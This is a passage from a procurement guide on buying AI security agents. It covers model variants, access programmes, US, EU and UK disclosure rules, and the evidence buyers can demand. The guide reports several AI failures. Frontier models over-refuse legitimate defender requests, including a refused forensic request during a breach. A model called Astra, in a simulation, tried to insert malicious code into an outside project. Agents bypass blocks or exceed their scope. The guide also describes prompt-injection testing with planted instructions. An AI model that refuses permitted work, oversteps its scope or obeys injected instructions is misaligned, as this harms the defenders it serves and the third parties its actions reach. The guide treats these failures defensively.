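Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* similarly distinguishes two variants with the same foundation, one for general use and one for finding and patching flaws. The security variant, Flash Cyber, is available to trusted defenders through the Fairwind Program. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* says the program combines it with CodeMender, an agent that finds, verifies and fixes flaws. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), covers the general variant and refers readers to the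 Gemini 3.7 Flash card for details of the architecture. Anyone buying Flash Cyber should ask for results from that variant, because specialised training may have changed its refusals and other behaviour.

A buyer may not be able to tell from a product's name which model it runs. When Google opened a preview of CodeMender in July, it offered customers its generally available models. Help Net Security's *Google’s Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber becomes a vulnerability hunter* (2026) reported that governments and trusted partners would get Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber through the same agent. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* reports that the enterprise preview was for testing and evaluation only, so a utility could not have used it in production. A reference from another CodeMender customer would be of limited use unless that customer had the same model.

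### Established products on other companies' models

Security companies often name their AI supplier without naming the exact model. OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* briefly describes its partners' products, and three of the descriptions show how much the detail varies.

| Product | Description of the underlying model | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike Falcon Cloud Security Risk Triage | "GPT cyber models" | Which generation, and on what terms |
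| Cisco AI Defense scanners | Cisco is "validating" Daybreak Blue and Red | Which models, and whether customers have them yet |
| Darktrace's incident analysis | "OpenAI models" | The model, its version and its access tier |

"GPT cyber models" could refer, for example, to GPT-5.5-Cyber or GPT-5.6-Cyber, which differ greatly in how much advanced work they complete. Darktrace's description could fit almost any OpenAI model. Cisco's description is clearer about the tiers, but its use of "validating" suggests the work may not have reached customers.

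These are brief promotional descriptions, and the companies may tell customers more in product documentation or under a confidentiality agreement. An integrator also has legitimate reasons to use more than one model. For example, it may send easy tasks to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. In that case, the distributor needs to know every model the product can use and what triggers a switch. It also needs exact version names. OpenAI's developer page *Daybreak Red* lists both a fixed version, "gpt-5.6-cyber", and an alias, "daybreak-red-latest", which could later point to a different model.

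If the distributor buys through an integrator, its requests may pass through the same account as other customers' requests. Integrators can attach a safety identifier to requests so that OpenAI can restrict one misbehaving user without affecting the others. If the integrator doesn't use these identifiers, another customer's misuse could interrupt the distributor's service.

### Safeguards that stop the defender

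A product can also fail by refusing legitimate work. Axios reported in August that frontier models were often refusing requests from many defenders. The problem is likely to be worst during an incident, when an analyst needs help with real malware or a working exploit and the request looks much like an attacker's.

Hugging Face had this problem while investigating the July breach. *The safety penalty*, by Cisco's security research arm, Cisco Talos, reports second-hand that the company's main cloud model refused a forensic request, and that switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, delayed the response. Cisco Talos points out that Hugging Face's business is hosting open-weight models and it could switch at short notice, while most organisations could not.

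Default settings may also stop a scanner from doing its main job. OpenAI restricts large-scale vulnerability research by AI agents for users outside its trusted-access programme. A product that works well on one demonstration program could hit this limit when the distributor uses it to scan a whole network. Monitoring can also interrupt work, and OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution* states that an API conversation cannot resume once it has been stopped. The integrator therefore has to build a way to hand the unfinished task to a person, who then checks what the agent has already changed.

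If only 5% of sessions triggered a fallback and the sessions were independent, a 20-session investigation would have about a 64% chance of at least one fallback. Not every fallback would matter, since the second model might answer well, but the distributor should plan for several interruptions a year.

Cisco Talos recommends measuring refusal rates and keeping a model that the defender controls. The defender could host it on its own hardware, rent dedicated capacity, or automatically send requests that a cloud model refuses to a smaller local one. It also suggests that a sector could share a model and govern it jointly.

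Measuring refusals is good advice for any buyer. Before signing, the distributor could replay records of past incidents through the product and count how often it refuses. The case for an unrestricted model is weaker. Such a model would be less likely to refuse a harmful instruction hidden in an attacker's files, and it would lack the developer's monitoring. Running one also takes equipment and expertise that a small utility is unlikely to have. If the distributor keeps one for emergencies, it should use it only to analyse copies of files, with no connection to live systems. Arranging the right access tier in advance and practising the manual procedure would be cheaper and would probably solve more of the problem.

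### What admission to an access programme proves

Developers present vetting as a protection, and it partly protects the buyer too. OpenAI controls Daybreak access through identity checks, account security, monitoring, limits on approved use and legal attestations. From 1 September, it required individual account holders to use hardware security keys, which make a stolen password much less useful. Restricting the most permissive models also means fewer of the distributor's attackers can use them. When the distributor buys through a partner, OpenAI expects the partner to help define what the agent may test and to review findings before anyone acts on them. This could make up for some of the expertise a small team lacks.

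The objection is that these checks cover only the customer's identity and intentions. *The waitlist is not the control* (Kale, 2026) argues that a vendor's decision to admit a company does not show that the company is ready. An identity check won't reveal that the distributor uses the same password for its billing server and its control room. When a partner holds the access, OpenAI has approved the partner and may know very little about the distributor.

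OpenAI's own advice supports the objection. The company "strongly encourages" Daybreak customers who use Codex to stop using full-access mode and let Auto-review check risky commands, which suggests that approved customers can still choose the riskier mode. OpenAI also leaves it to customers to isolate the agent, test that isolation and define the scope. A customer's admission is therefore reasonable evidence that the developer has tried to prevent misuse, but almost no evidence about whether that customer can run the tool safely.

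Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* names governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications services as examples of priority defenders. An electricity distributor may well qualify, but it should confirm its eligibility before planning around a restricted model.

### Matching one product to its evidence

Suppose an integrator offers the distributor a code-review agent that runs on Astra. The agent would read a copy of the billing software and draft patches for engineers to approve. The second column draws on OpenAI's published tests, and the third contains the integrator's hypothetical answers to the distributor's questions.

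| Setting | OpenAI's tests of Astra | Product on offer | Does the evidence carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version and effort | Astra, often at the highest reasoning setting | Astra, at medium effort to save money | Partly; ask for results at medium effort |
| Access tier | Daybreak Blue for the published benchmark results | Blue, through the integrator's approval | Yes for the tier; default safeguards don't count |
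| Interface | Codex and simulated environments | API connection with alerts but no automatic stop | Not for claims that monitoring can halt a task |
| System instructions | With and without OpenAI's confirmation policy | The integrator's own text | Only the results without the policy |
| Retrieval | Hostile instructions in OpenAI's test material | Code, support tickets and supplier emails | Weakly; test with the distributor's own documents |
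| Connected tools | Security research tools and simulated office software | Code repository and ticketing system | Partly; test both connections |
| Permissions | Varied, including broad freedom in a laboratory | Read a copy of the code and draft patches | Not directly, but the agent can do less harm |
| Data retention | Affects monitoring and alerts more than test scores | Zero data retention | Alerts may lack reasons; keep local records |
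| Filters and fine-tuning | OpenAI's cyber safeguards off in some tests | A filter that removes passwords; no fine-tuning | No evidence about the filter; ask the integrator to test it |

The permissions matter more than anything else in the table, so counting the matching rows would be misleading. The agent cannot reach a live system, so an engineer can reject a bad patch and the missing automatic stop is tolerable. Such limited work can still be valuable. After recent attacks on American water systems, utilities used support from OpenAI to review code and configurations and develop patches while the water systems kept running.

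If the distributor later lets the agent install its own patches, the same missing stop becomes a serious weakness, even though the model and its system card have not changed. The supplier emails are easier to deal with because the agent doesn't need them to review billing code, so the distributor can disconnect them before the trial begins.

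## What procurement rules and disclosure laws already require

The integrator in that example answered the distributor's questions voluntarily. US federal procurement rules specify what agencies should ask for, and laws in Europe and some American states require developers to publish information regardless of who the customer is. A private utility can use the published information and copy the federal requirements. But most of these rules deal with bias, data protection or catastrophic harm, so a buyer who collects every required document may still know little about how an agent will behave on its network.

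### Testing before purchase

The federal rule closest to what a security buyer needs is an April 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets purchasing policy for the US government. OMB's director, Vought (2025), told agencies in *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22) to test AI products before awarding a contract "to the greatest extent practicable" and to consider building a test environment on their own networks. The memorandum applies to solicitations issued since the end of September 2025.

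The contract must let the agency keep monitoring the product after the award, for example every quarter. For its own evaluations, the agency must use data it has defined itself. That data should resemble what the product handles in real use, and the vendor should not have access to it. The vendor must give the agency the access and time to finish these evaluations. If the vendor runs the tests instead, the agency must ask for enough detail to verify or reproduce them where practicable. An official must also authorise the system before it goes live.

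Any buyer would do well to use a test the vendor hasn't seen, because it is hard to train for. But M-25-22 lets each agency decide what to test. One agency might check whether a security agent stays within its limits, while another might check only whether it finds known flaws, and both would comply.

The memorandum also excludes national security systems and common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors. A product sold as an AI agent is clearly covered. A long-established security console that gains an AI feature in an update is harder to classify. If the agency finds that the console is widely available to the public and has substantial uses apart from AI, the product probably falls outside the rules, even if the new feature can change a firewall.

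### The "unbiased AI" documents

OMB's second memorandum, M-26-04, followed in December 2025. It carries out an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, lists four things that agencies must request from every vendor:

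- the acceptable use policy, which the developer usually writes;
- a model, system or data card;
- resources for users, such as tutorials and developer guides;
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles.

An agency can ask for more if its planned use calls for it. The optional items include the instructions the system gives the model, bias test results and, when the vendor is not the developer, any filters, fine-tuning or instructions the vendor has added. The distributor had to ask its integrator about such additions.

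M-26-04 contains no test of cyber capability or of whether an agent stays within scope, and any extra request under it should bear directly on its two principles, truthfulness and neutrality. It mentions security operations only in a footnote, which suggests that truthfulness will probably matter more than neutrality in a tool that summarises security incidents. An agent that lies to an engineer about whether a patch passed its tests arguably breaches the truthfulness principle, because the engineer asked for factual information. But an agent that attacked a stranger's server would comply if it reported the attack accurately.

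Under another footnote, agencies may use the same disclosures more broadly when they compare offers, provided that the solicitation includes relevant evaluation factors. An agency buying a vulnerability scanner could state in the solicitation that it will score evidence that the AI stays within its assigned scope, and then look for that evidence in the system card.

Hickok (2026) criticises the memorandum for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The text supports both criticisms, since none of the four required items has to come from an outside tester and agencies need to amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". OMB also acknowledges that a reseller may have less information than the developer and may depend on the developer's cooperation. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

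The Defense Department turned the memorandum into standard contract language in October 2026. MeriTalk, a publication on government technology, reports that the department's templates call for the same basic documents and give contractors 15 business days to respond to a written notice of an apparent violation. That may be reasonable for a dispute about a biased answer, but if a security agent exceeds its permissions, the contractor needs to respond within minutes. Officials can tailor the language to the risk of each purchase, so a team buying security tools could set a shorter deadline.

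### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, issued a contract clause for language models, GSAR 552.239-7001, on 28 September 2026. It took effect on 19 October. Most of its terms concern who may see, keep or train on government data.

The clause applies only if the government is buying a system in which a language model is a material feature and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. An agent that reads an agency's source code would normally meet both conditions. However, the clause excludes contractors' internal systems that the government does not buy or use directly, even if they incidentally process government data (Mondaq, 2026). A security company that runs an agent on its own platform and gives the agency only a report might claim this exclusion. Some of OpenAI's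 partners deliver their services in a similar way, so an agency buying such a service should have the contracting officer state in the contract that the clause applies.

Main contractors must pass relevant duties down to subcontractors that handle government data while designing, developing, deploying or running the AI. This data-handling limit follows an argument that Nvidia's head of external affairs made over the summer, quoted in FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." The limit is sensible for a clause about data, but it can leave out the developer, which knows the model best. If a cloud host runs the model and the developer never sees the agency's prompts, the developer may have no duties under the clause. The main contractor still has to report changes and incidents, and The Legal 500's *GSA’s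 New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) warns that the contractor may depend on the model's provider for the information.

The clause sets several deadlines for notices.

| Event | When the contractor must notify the government |
|---|---|
| The contractor adds or replaces a model | 30 calendar days in advance |
| The developer retires a model | Within 5 business days of the developer's notice |
| A change materially weakens safety guardrails or degrades performance | Within 7 calendar days |
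| The contractor learns of a material violation of the clause | Within 72 hours |
| A security incident may affect government data | Within 72 hours of discovery, then daily updates |

The seven-day notice is especially useful for a security tool because a model update can make an agent more likely to bypass a block without changing anything the customer would notice. The incident notice is narrower. If an agency's agent slipped malicious code into an outside open-source project, as Astra tried to do in AISI's simulation, but put no government data at risk, the contractor might not have to report it as an incident.

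The clause does cover some of what an agent does. According to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, contractors must provide "commercially reasonable means" for human oversight, intervention and tracing. When the system works through several steps, the government must also be able to see a summary of the steps it records, though an investigator would probably want the full record. Mondaq notes that the final definition of the model's data outputs no longer includes metadata and logs, so an agency that wants to own those logs should say so separately in the contract.

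The government can suspend use of the model at any time and can run automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, "safety" and any other factors it chooses. An agency could use these assessments to measure how often an agent acts outside its scope, but the clause doesn't require this measurement or set a passing score.

GSA dropped most of the "unbiased AI" language after two rounds of comments, but FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’* reports that contractors must still supply, on request, documentation and test methods related to those principles.

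*Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill by Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand that would cover AI companies with Defense Department deals worth at least $100 million. These companies would have to report past evasions of safeguards and "unprompted autonomous actions", recertify their information at least every 90 days, and report worrying conduct by a model within seven days of finding it material. Even if the bill passes, the reports would go to the Pentagon, so the distributor might never see them.

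### Executive Order 14409 and the classified benchmark

The government has started to assess cyber capability directly, but in secret. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order rejects "overly burdensome regulation" and sets up a voluntary review.

Federal agencies develop a classified benchmark for advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides whether a model meets the threshold for a "covered frontier model". A participating developer gives the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government and the developer choose those partners together, partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

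An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) quotes David Sacks, a former White House adviser, as saying the shorter period lets companies take part without delaying their releases. He also said the framework should apply only to models that represent a "meaningful step-change" in cyber capability. A buyer should therefore not assume that the government has reviewed a minor update to a model it reviewed earlier.

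The label means a model is powerful enough to need special handling, not that it is safe. OpenAI's Critical rating is similar in this respect, but OpenAI publishes its threshold and many of its test results. If a vendor tells the distributor that its model has "been through the government's process", the distributor should ask which version the government examined and whether the vendor can share any findings.

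The order could still help the distributor get access to a model, because it directs the US cybersecurity agency CISA to help infrastructure operators obtain security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Biometric Update's *Trump’s frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered* points out that the order doesn't settle whether those operators have the staff to run the tools securely.

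Few of the documents issued since then help with a purchase. On 10 June, CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which requires civilian agencies to rely less on fixed severity scores when dealing with software flaws. It does not cover how to judge the tools that find those flaws. In August, an official confirmed that the voluntary framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not published it in September. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the NSA's deputy director would not say which companies were taking part.

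Government action can also interrupt a customer's service. De Mooy (2026) writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that during the eight weeks after the order, an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days. A distributor that depended solely on one of those models would have needed another way to work during the shutdown.

On 29 September, several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which addresses the scope of agents' actions, a question the purchasing rules leave out. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it calls for companies to ensure that their models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways, and to have an outside auditor or evaluator check their controls. But the accord is voluntary and names no common auditor or test method, and the auditors report to a committee of the company's own board.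 A buyer could reasonably ask a company that signed it for a summary of the auditor's findings, though the company could refuse.

### How purchasing can make a voluntary review compulsory

The executive order forbids agencies from treating its framework as a licensing system. In *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, Tillipman (2026), a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, argues that the government can make developers take part without licensing them, because it is also a customer. Tillipman describes three ways this could happen.

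Congress could write the requirement into purchasing law, as it did for accessibility with Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which required agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. Vendors found it cheaper to build accessibility into every product than to maintain a separate federal version, and private customers began to ask for the same accessibility paperwork.

The executive branch could also act without Congress, through OMB memoranda and changes to acquisition regulations. FedRAMP, the federal programme for authorising cloud services, began as OMB guidance. In practice, vendors soon needed FedRAMP authorisation to sell to the government, and Congress later made the programme law.

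The least visible way to get vendors to take part in the review is through the contracts that individual officials already write. A contracting officer could score vendors higher for taking part without requiring it. Vendors that want to win would then take part, and participation could later become a minimum condition. A main contractor might also demand participation from its suppliers, because it can face claims under the False Claims Act if a supplier's failure makes the contractor's own certifications false.

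The "unbiased AI" rules began with a July 2025 executive order, which led to M-26-04 that December and to the Defense Department's contract templates the following October. The Energy Department has gone further, with a clause that binds subcontractors at every tier. A developer that never signs a federal contract can therefore still face federal requirements through a customer.

There is less evidence that this has happened to the cyber review. Published summaries of the GSA clause and the defence templates mention no duty to take part in it. Industry also got the GSA clause weakened before it took effect, so a requirement that starts to spread through contracts may be weakened too. But an agency could favour participants in its scoring without a new rule, and outsiders would find this hard to detect. Tillipman's prediction is plausible but not yet established.

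Federal customers' requirements could be good or bad for a private buyer such as a utility. If they demand a useful document, the vendor will already have produced it and has little reason to withhold it from the utility. But if they demand participation in a classified review, the utility learns only that the vendor took part, not what the review found.

### Should the benchmark stay secret?

There are good reasons to keep the test itself secret. Tillipman accepts that developers would quickly learn to game a published set of prompts, attack methods and scoring rules. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, adds that adversaries could work out from a published test which exploits the government can and can't detect. A public test can also lose its value through contamination, which may have inflated Astra's ExploitBench score.

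These arguments don't justify keeping the threshold and the outcome secret as well. De Mooy compares the review with export controls, where the government published limits such as encryption key length but kept its assessment methods classified. The comparison is imperfect because a capability score depends on the test used, while anyone can measure a key. But OpenAI has published a description of its Critical threshold without revealing its unpublished test problems, and the government could do the same.

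The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres conduct independent assessments and that the government's standards institute publish criteria for trusted partners. Tillipman would make CAISI, which already tests models, responsible for the public standard and have the NSA contribute the classified details.

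Published criteria for trusted partners would help the distributor most, because it needs to know whether it can qualify for early access and what security it would have to show first. It has no use for the government's exploit collection.

### Laws that make developers disclose

Disclosure laws apply to developers whether or not they sell to a government. Of these laws, the European Union's AI Act addresses the supply chain most directly. Since 2 August 2025, it has required providers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build AI systems on those models. The documentation covers the model's capabilities, limitations and acceptable uses, and what those companies need to integrate it properly. Providers of some open-source models are exempt unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

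This right belongs to the integrator. A distributor that only uses the finished product is a "deployer" under the Act and can't demand the model documentation from the developer, so it should ask the integrator to obtain the documents and share what it can. Under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for these models, the developer normally has 14 days to answer the integrator's requests for further information. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

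The safety chapter is the most relevant to a security tool. Signatories must assess systemic risks, including cyberattacks and loss of control, and are generally expected to involve outside evaluators. They send the full reports to the EU's AI Office but publish summaries only where needed to assess or reduce the risks, so a buyer may learn little that isn't already in the system card.

The Act gives deployers stronger rights for "high-risk" systems, including the right to instructions that cover accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and human oversight. The EU has postponed these rules to December 2027 for uses such as safety components in the electricity supply. The Act's recitals say that components used solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. A tool that only scans the distributor's network would therefore probably not be high-risk, but one that also adjusted relays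 to keep the supply stable might be. The distributor should get legal advice before it lets a scanner adjust relays.

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and to release a transparency report with each new frontier model. The report must summarise the developer's assessment of catastrophic risks and state how far outside evaluators were involved. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about those risks, which gives buyers somewhat more reason to trust what developers publish. Developers can redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe and justify each redaction.

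The law is less useful for ordinary failures such as a local blackout, which would probably fall below its threshold for catastrophic risk. Developers report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, but those reports are exempt from public records requests. Only the state's attorney general can seek the law's civil penalties, so a customer who wants a remedy needs to have one written into a contract.

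New York's RAISE Act, as amended, closely follows California's law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. As in California, a buyer can get the developer's published framework but has no right to the incident reports.

Illinois's SB 315 differs by covering outside audits as well as disclosure. An audit would be more useful to a buyer than another developer self-report, if the buyer can see the findings. Before relying on the measure, the distributor should check its legal status, its start date and whether developers must publish anything from the audit.

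### Guidance for UK public bodies and rules for banks

British guidance addresses the distributor's practical questions more directly but does not bind vendors. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published in January 2025, asks developers to test their systems for security before release and share the findings with the organisations that will run them. It asks those organisations to do their own testing before deployment, preferably with independent testers. It also recommends giving an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems and assessing the risk of each permission. A public body can write these commitments into its tender. The government's *AI Playbook*, published in February 2025, adds advice on buying AI and keeping meaningful human control over it.

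Banks often have more power than other buyers because their regulators expect them to insist on certain rights. Since March 2022, the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority has expected a bank's contract for material outsourcing to give the bank, its auditors and the regulator access to the supplier's relevant data, systems and premises (supervisory statement SS2/21). The bank may rely on certificates or join other customers in a shared audit, but it has to judge whether that evidence is good enough for its own risks. It also needs a tested plan for leaving the supplier. The joint guidance of May 2026 gives similar weight to fallback arrangements.

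These rules apply whatever the supplier sells, so they cover an AI agent without mentioning AI specifically. But because they are so general, an auditor could confirm that an integrator encrypts its data and vets its staff without checking whether the agent follows instructions hidden in a log file. A bank should therefore use its right of access to ask for the agent's test results and for records of what it did in earlier deployments. The distributor in this example has no such regulator behind it, but it can ask for the same contract terms, especially if the integrator already gives them to banks.

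The table shows what each instrument can provide and what the buyer would still have to find out.

| Instrument and start date | What a buyer can obtain | Who is covered | Security question left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-22 (September 2025) | Tests before award; continuing evaluation on data the vendor hasn't seen | US federal agencies, except for national security systems | Which behaviours the agency should test |
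| M-26-04 (December 2025) | Use policy, card, user resources and feedback channel; more on request | US federal agencies buying language models | Whether the agent stays within scope |
| Defense Department templates (October 2026) | The same documents; a reply within 15 business days | Defense Department purchases of language models | What happens when an agent needs stopping at once |
| GSAR 552.239-7001 (October 2026) | Data protections, notices, oversight tools and a summary of the agent's steps | GSA purchases in which a model handles government data | What score an agent must reach on any safety test |
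| Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | Possible early access through a trusted-partner scheme | Developers that volunteer; partners chosen without public criteria | What the government found |
| White House Accord (September 2026) | Nothing by right; a buyer can ask for audit findings | AI companies that signed | Whether auditors test agents in a comparable way |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice (August 2025) | Model documentation, through the integrator | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU; signatories to the code | How the finished product behaves |
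| California SB 53 (January 2026) | Safety framework and transparency reports | Large frontier developers | Failures too small to count as catastrophic |
| New York RAISE Act (January 2027) | Published safety framework | Large frontier developers | Details of reported incidents |
| Illinois SB 315 (check status and date) | Possibly findings from an outside audit | Frontier developers | Whether customers can see the audit |
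| UK AI cyber security code (January 2025) | Security test findings, if the vendor follows the code | Developers and operators that adopt it | Whether the vendor has complied |
| PRA SS2/21 (March 2022) | Access, audit and exit rights | Banks and insurers that the PRA supervises | Whether the audit examines the agent's behaviour |

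## The documents to demand before deployment

None of these rules requires a vendor to hand over everything a security buyer needs, so the distributor has to define its own evidence package, the documents and test results it requires before it approves deployment. TAIRC's *A Minimum Viable Evidence Package for Public-Sector AI Procurement*, an article from a group that researches AI evaluation and documentation, offers a good test of completeness. A qualified reviewer should be able to reconstruct the decision from the written record, without relying on the sales presentation. The package is incomplete if an answer exists only in someone's memory of a meeting.

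TAIRC recommends that the buyer write the first document itself. The distributor would state the task, the uses it forbids and who can accept the remaining risk. It should also name who will repair the flaws the tool finds. Digital Watch's *UK's NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities* reports a National Cyber Security Centre warning that finding flaws could make an organisation less secure if its team has no process for ranking and fixing them. Three engineers who receive 400 confirmed flaws in the first week can't repair them all, and the list would be valuable to an intruder.

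### The package item by item

| Item | Question it answers | Who can supply it | Adequate answer | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and version of every model | Which models will handle the buyer's data? | Integrator, with the developer's confirmation | Exact version names, including fallback models, and what triggers a switch | A brand name, or an alias that could later point to another model |
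| Current capability rating and its reasoning | How much damage could the model do in hostile hands? | Developer | Level, date, framework version, and whether the developer confirmed the level or only failed to rule it out | A level without reasons, or a rating for a related model |
| Dated system card | Which failures has the developer already seen? | Developer | A saved file with its list of changes and the pages that apply to this model | A bare link, or a card for a different model |
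| Full third-party reports | What did outside testers find? | Tester or developer | Method, number of runs, safeguards in force, access, time allowed, who paid and who controlled publication | "Independently evaluated", with no report |
| Statement of configuration | Is this the system that the tests covered? | Integrator; the buyer adds the permissions | A dated record of every setting that affects behaviour | "Standard enterprise settings" |
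| Test results for the product | How does this agent behave in similar work? | Integrator, or a tester it hires | Counts as well as percentages, with each kind of failure described | A demonstration, or scores for the model alone |
| Monitoring and stopping | Who notices misbehaviour, and who can halt it? | Integrator; developer for its own monitors | Named teams, response times and a plan for half-finished changes | "The AI provider monitors usage" |
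| Component inventory and data flows | What else is in the product, and where does data go? | Integrator and cloud host | A machine-readable list, a map of outside services, and gaps marked as unknown | A list that leaves out the models |
| Conventional security certification | Does the vendor protect its own systems? | Integrator and cloud host | A current report whose scope includes this product | A badge, or a certificate for another service |
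| Incident history | What has gone wrong in real use? | Integrator and developer | Dated incidents, near misses and fixes, with the number of deployments | "No reportable incidents" |
| Policy on model changes | Will the product change without warning? | Integrator | Notice periods, a definition of a material change, retesting and rollback | A right to change anything at any time |

The system card is the easiest of these to obtain, yet buyers seldom ask for one. In March 2026 the British trade association techUK held a half-day workshop for vendors, procurement staff, lawyers and risk managers. Its summary, *Lessons from the AI procurement frontline* (2026), reports that buyers rarely request model cards, largely because most procurement professionals don't know how to interpret them. The evidence comes from a single workshop and includes no figures, but the explanation is plausible, since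 a card can run to more than 200 pages.

The distributor can ask the vendor to find the evidence in the system card, since training every procurement officer to read these cards isn't realistic. For each safety claim in its proposal, the vendor would give the page of the card, the test conditions and any differences between those conditions and the product. An engineer could check a handful of these references in an afternoon. The distributor should disregard any claim for which the vendor can't find evidence.

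Test results for the product deserve the most effort because no public document can replace them. To test whether the agent stays within its scope, the integrator can give it tasks that it could complete by a forbidden shortcut and count how often it takes the shortcut. To test resistance to prompt injection, the integrator can plant instructions in logs, code comments and support tickets, then report how often the agent follows them on a single attempt and over repeated attempts. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that small changes in wording can alter the results of many agent evaluations, and that these results only partly reflect real conditions. The integrator should therefore vary the wording and report the spread of results.

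For a tool that drafts patches, the distributor also needs to know how many patches fix the flaw and how many break something else. A count of flaws found doesn't show whether the flaws are real or whether the fixes work. A commentary in SecurityWeek suggests asking how the vendor confirms that a flaw is real and how it checks that the fix works without causing operational problems or new vulnerabilities.

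The number of test runs limits what failure rate an integrator can claim. By the 3/*n* rule, an integrator needs about 300 runs without a failure to claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. That is feasible for a read-only tool. But an agent that takes 200 unsupervised actions a week takes 10,400 a year. To show with the same confidence that it would average less than one serious failure a year, the integrator would need about 31,000 realistic runs without a serious failure. Few integrators will have that many, so permission to act unsupervised has to depend partly on hard limits, such as credentials that don't work on the control network.

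Official guidance is most detailed on the component inventory. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with other national agencies, covers the kind of equipment a distributor runs. It suggests that operators require a software bill of materials for AI components, according to GovWin IQ's *CISA’s Tips on Securely Integrating AI in OT Points the Way*. In July, the agencies published a general list of what such a document should contain, CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) notes that AI systems and cloud software may need additional entries.

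The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) has proposed entries for AI, including each model's version and its hash, a short code computed from the model's files that changes if the files change. The hash is of little use to a distributor that reaches the model over the internet, because the distributor has no files to check. The entries on data would be more useful. They cover the outside services the system calls, the path information takes between them, and whether the vendor uses customers' data to improve the model.

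Friedman and Leiserson (2026), in *Driving AI Transparency*, doubt that the G7 list can serve as a minimum, because none of its 48 fields is mandatory and some, such as security controls, are open-ended. They support AI inventories but point out that an inventory shows what a system is built from, not how it behaves at a given moment. An agent may connect to new tools or start other agents while it works. An inventory still helps a distributor find out quickly whether it is affected when somebody discovers a flaw in a component.

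An incident history is harder to judge. A clean record means more from an integrator whose agent has run at 80 customers for two years than from one that has run three pilots. It means little if the integrator keeps poor logs, so the distributor should ask how the integrator would have noticed an incident.

### Three levels of authority

The distributor doesn't need every item before it lets a tool read a copy of some code. The joint guidance of May 2026 recommends phased deployment and classifying an agent's actions by likelihood, impact and reversibility. The assignment of documents to three levels below is an inference from how much harm a failure could do at each level and whether a person could catch it first. The guidance doesn't set these levels or assign documents to them.

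| Item | Read only | Propose changes | Act unsupervised | Public or confidential | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model identity and version | Required | Required | Required | Often confidential | Official: G7 list |
| Capability rating | Ask | Ask | Required | Public | Inferred |
| System card | Required | Required | Required | Public | Official for US federal agencies; keeping a dated copy is inferred |
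| Third-party reports | Ask | Ask | Required | Summaries public, full reports often confidential | UK code covers sharing test findings; details of access and funding are inferred |
| Configuration | Required | Required | Required | Confidential | Mostly inferred; US agencies may request parts |
| Product tests | Prompt injection and data leaks | Also scope and faulty patches | Also long tasks, stopping and unanswered requests | Confidential | Joint guidance calls for testing; the choice of tests is inferred |
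| Monitoring and stopping | Ask | Required | Required, with a live demonstration | Developer's part public, the rest confidential | Official: joint guidance |
| Components and data flows | Data flows | Both | Both | Confidential | Official: CISA and G7 |
| Security certification | Required | Required | Required | Certificate often public, full report confidential | FedRAMP for US federal cloud services; customary elsewhere |
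| Incident history | Ask | Required | Required | Confidential | Inferred |
| Model changes | Ask | Required | Required, with advance notice | Usually in the contract | Official for GSA purchases; inferred elsewhere |

"Ask" means that the distributor should request the item and record the answer, but can go ahead without it.

The agent's credentials and connections determine its level, whatever the vendor calls the product. A scanner that sends traffic to live equipment could crash it, so it belongs with the unsupervised tools unless an engineer approves each scan. An agent that reads a copy of the code but has an open internet connection isn't read-only, because it can send the code elsewhere or attack someone.

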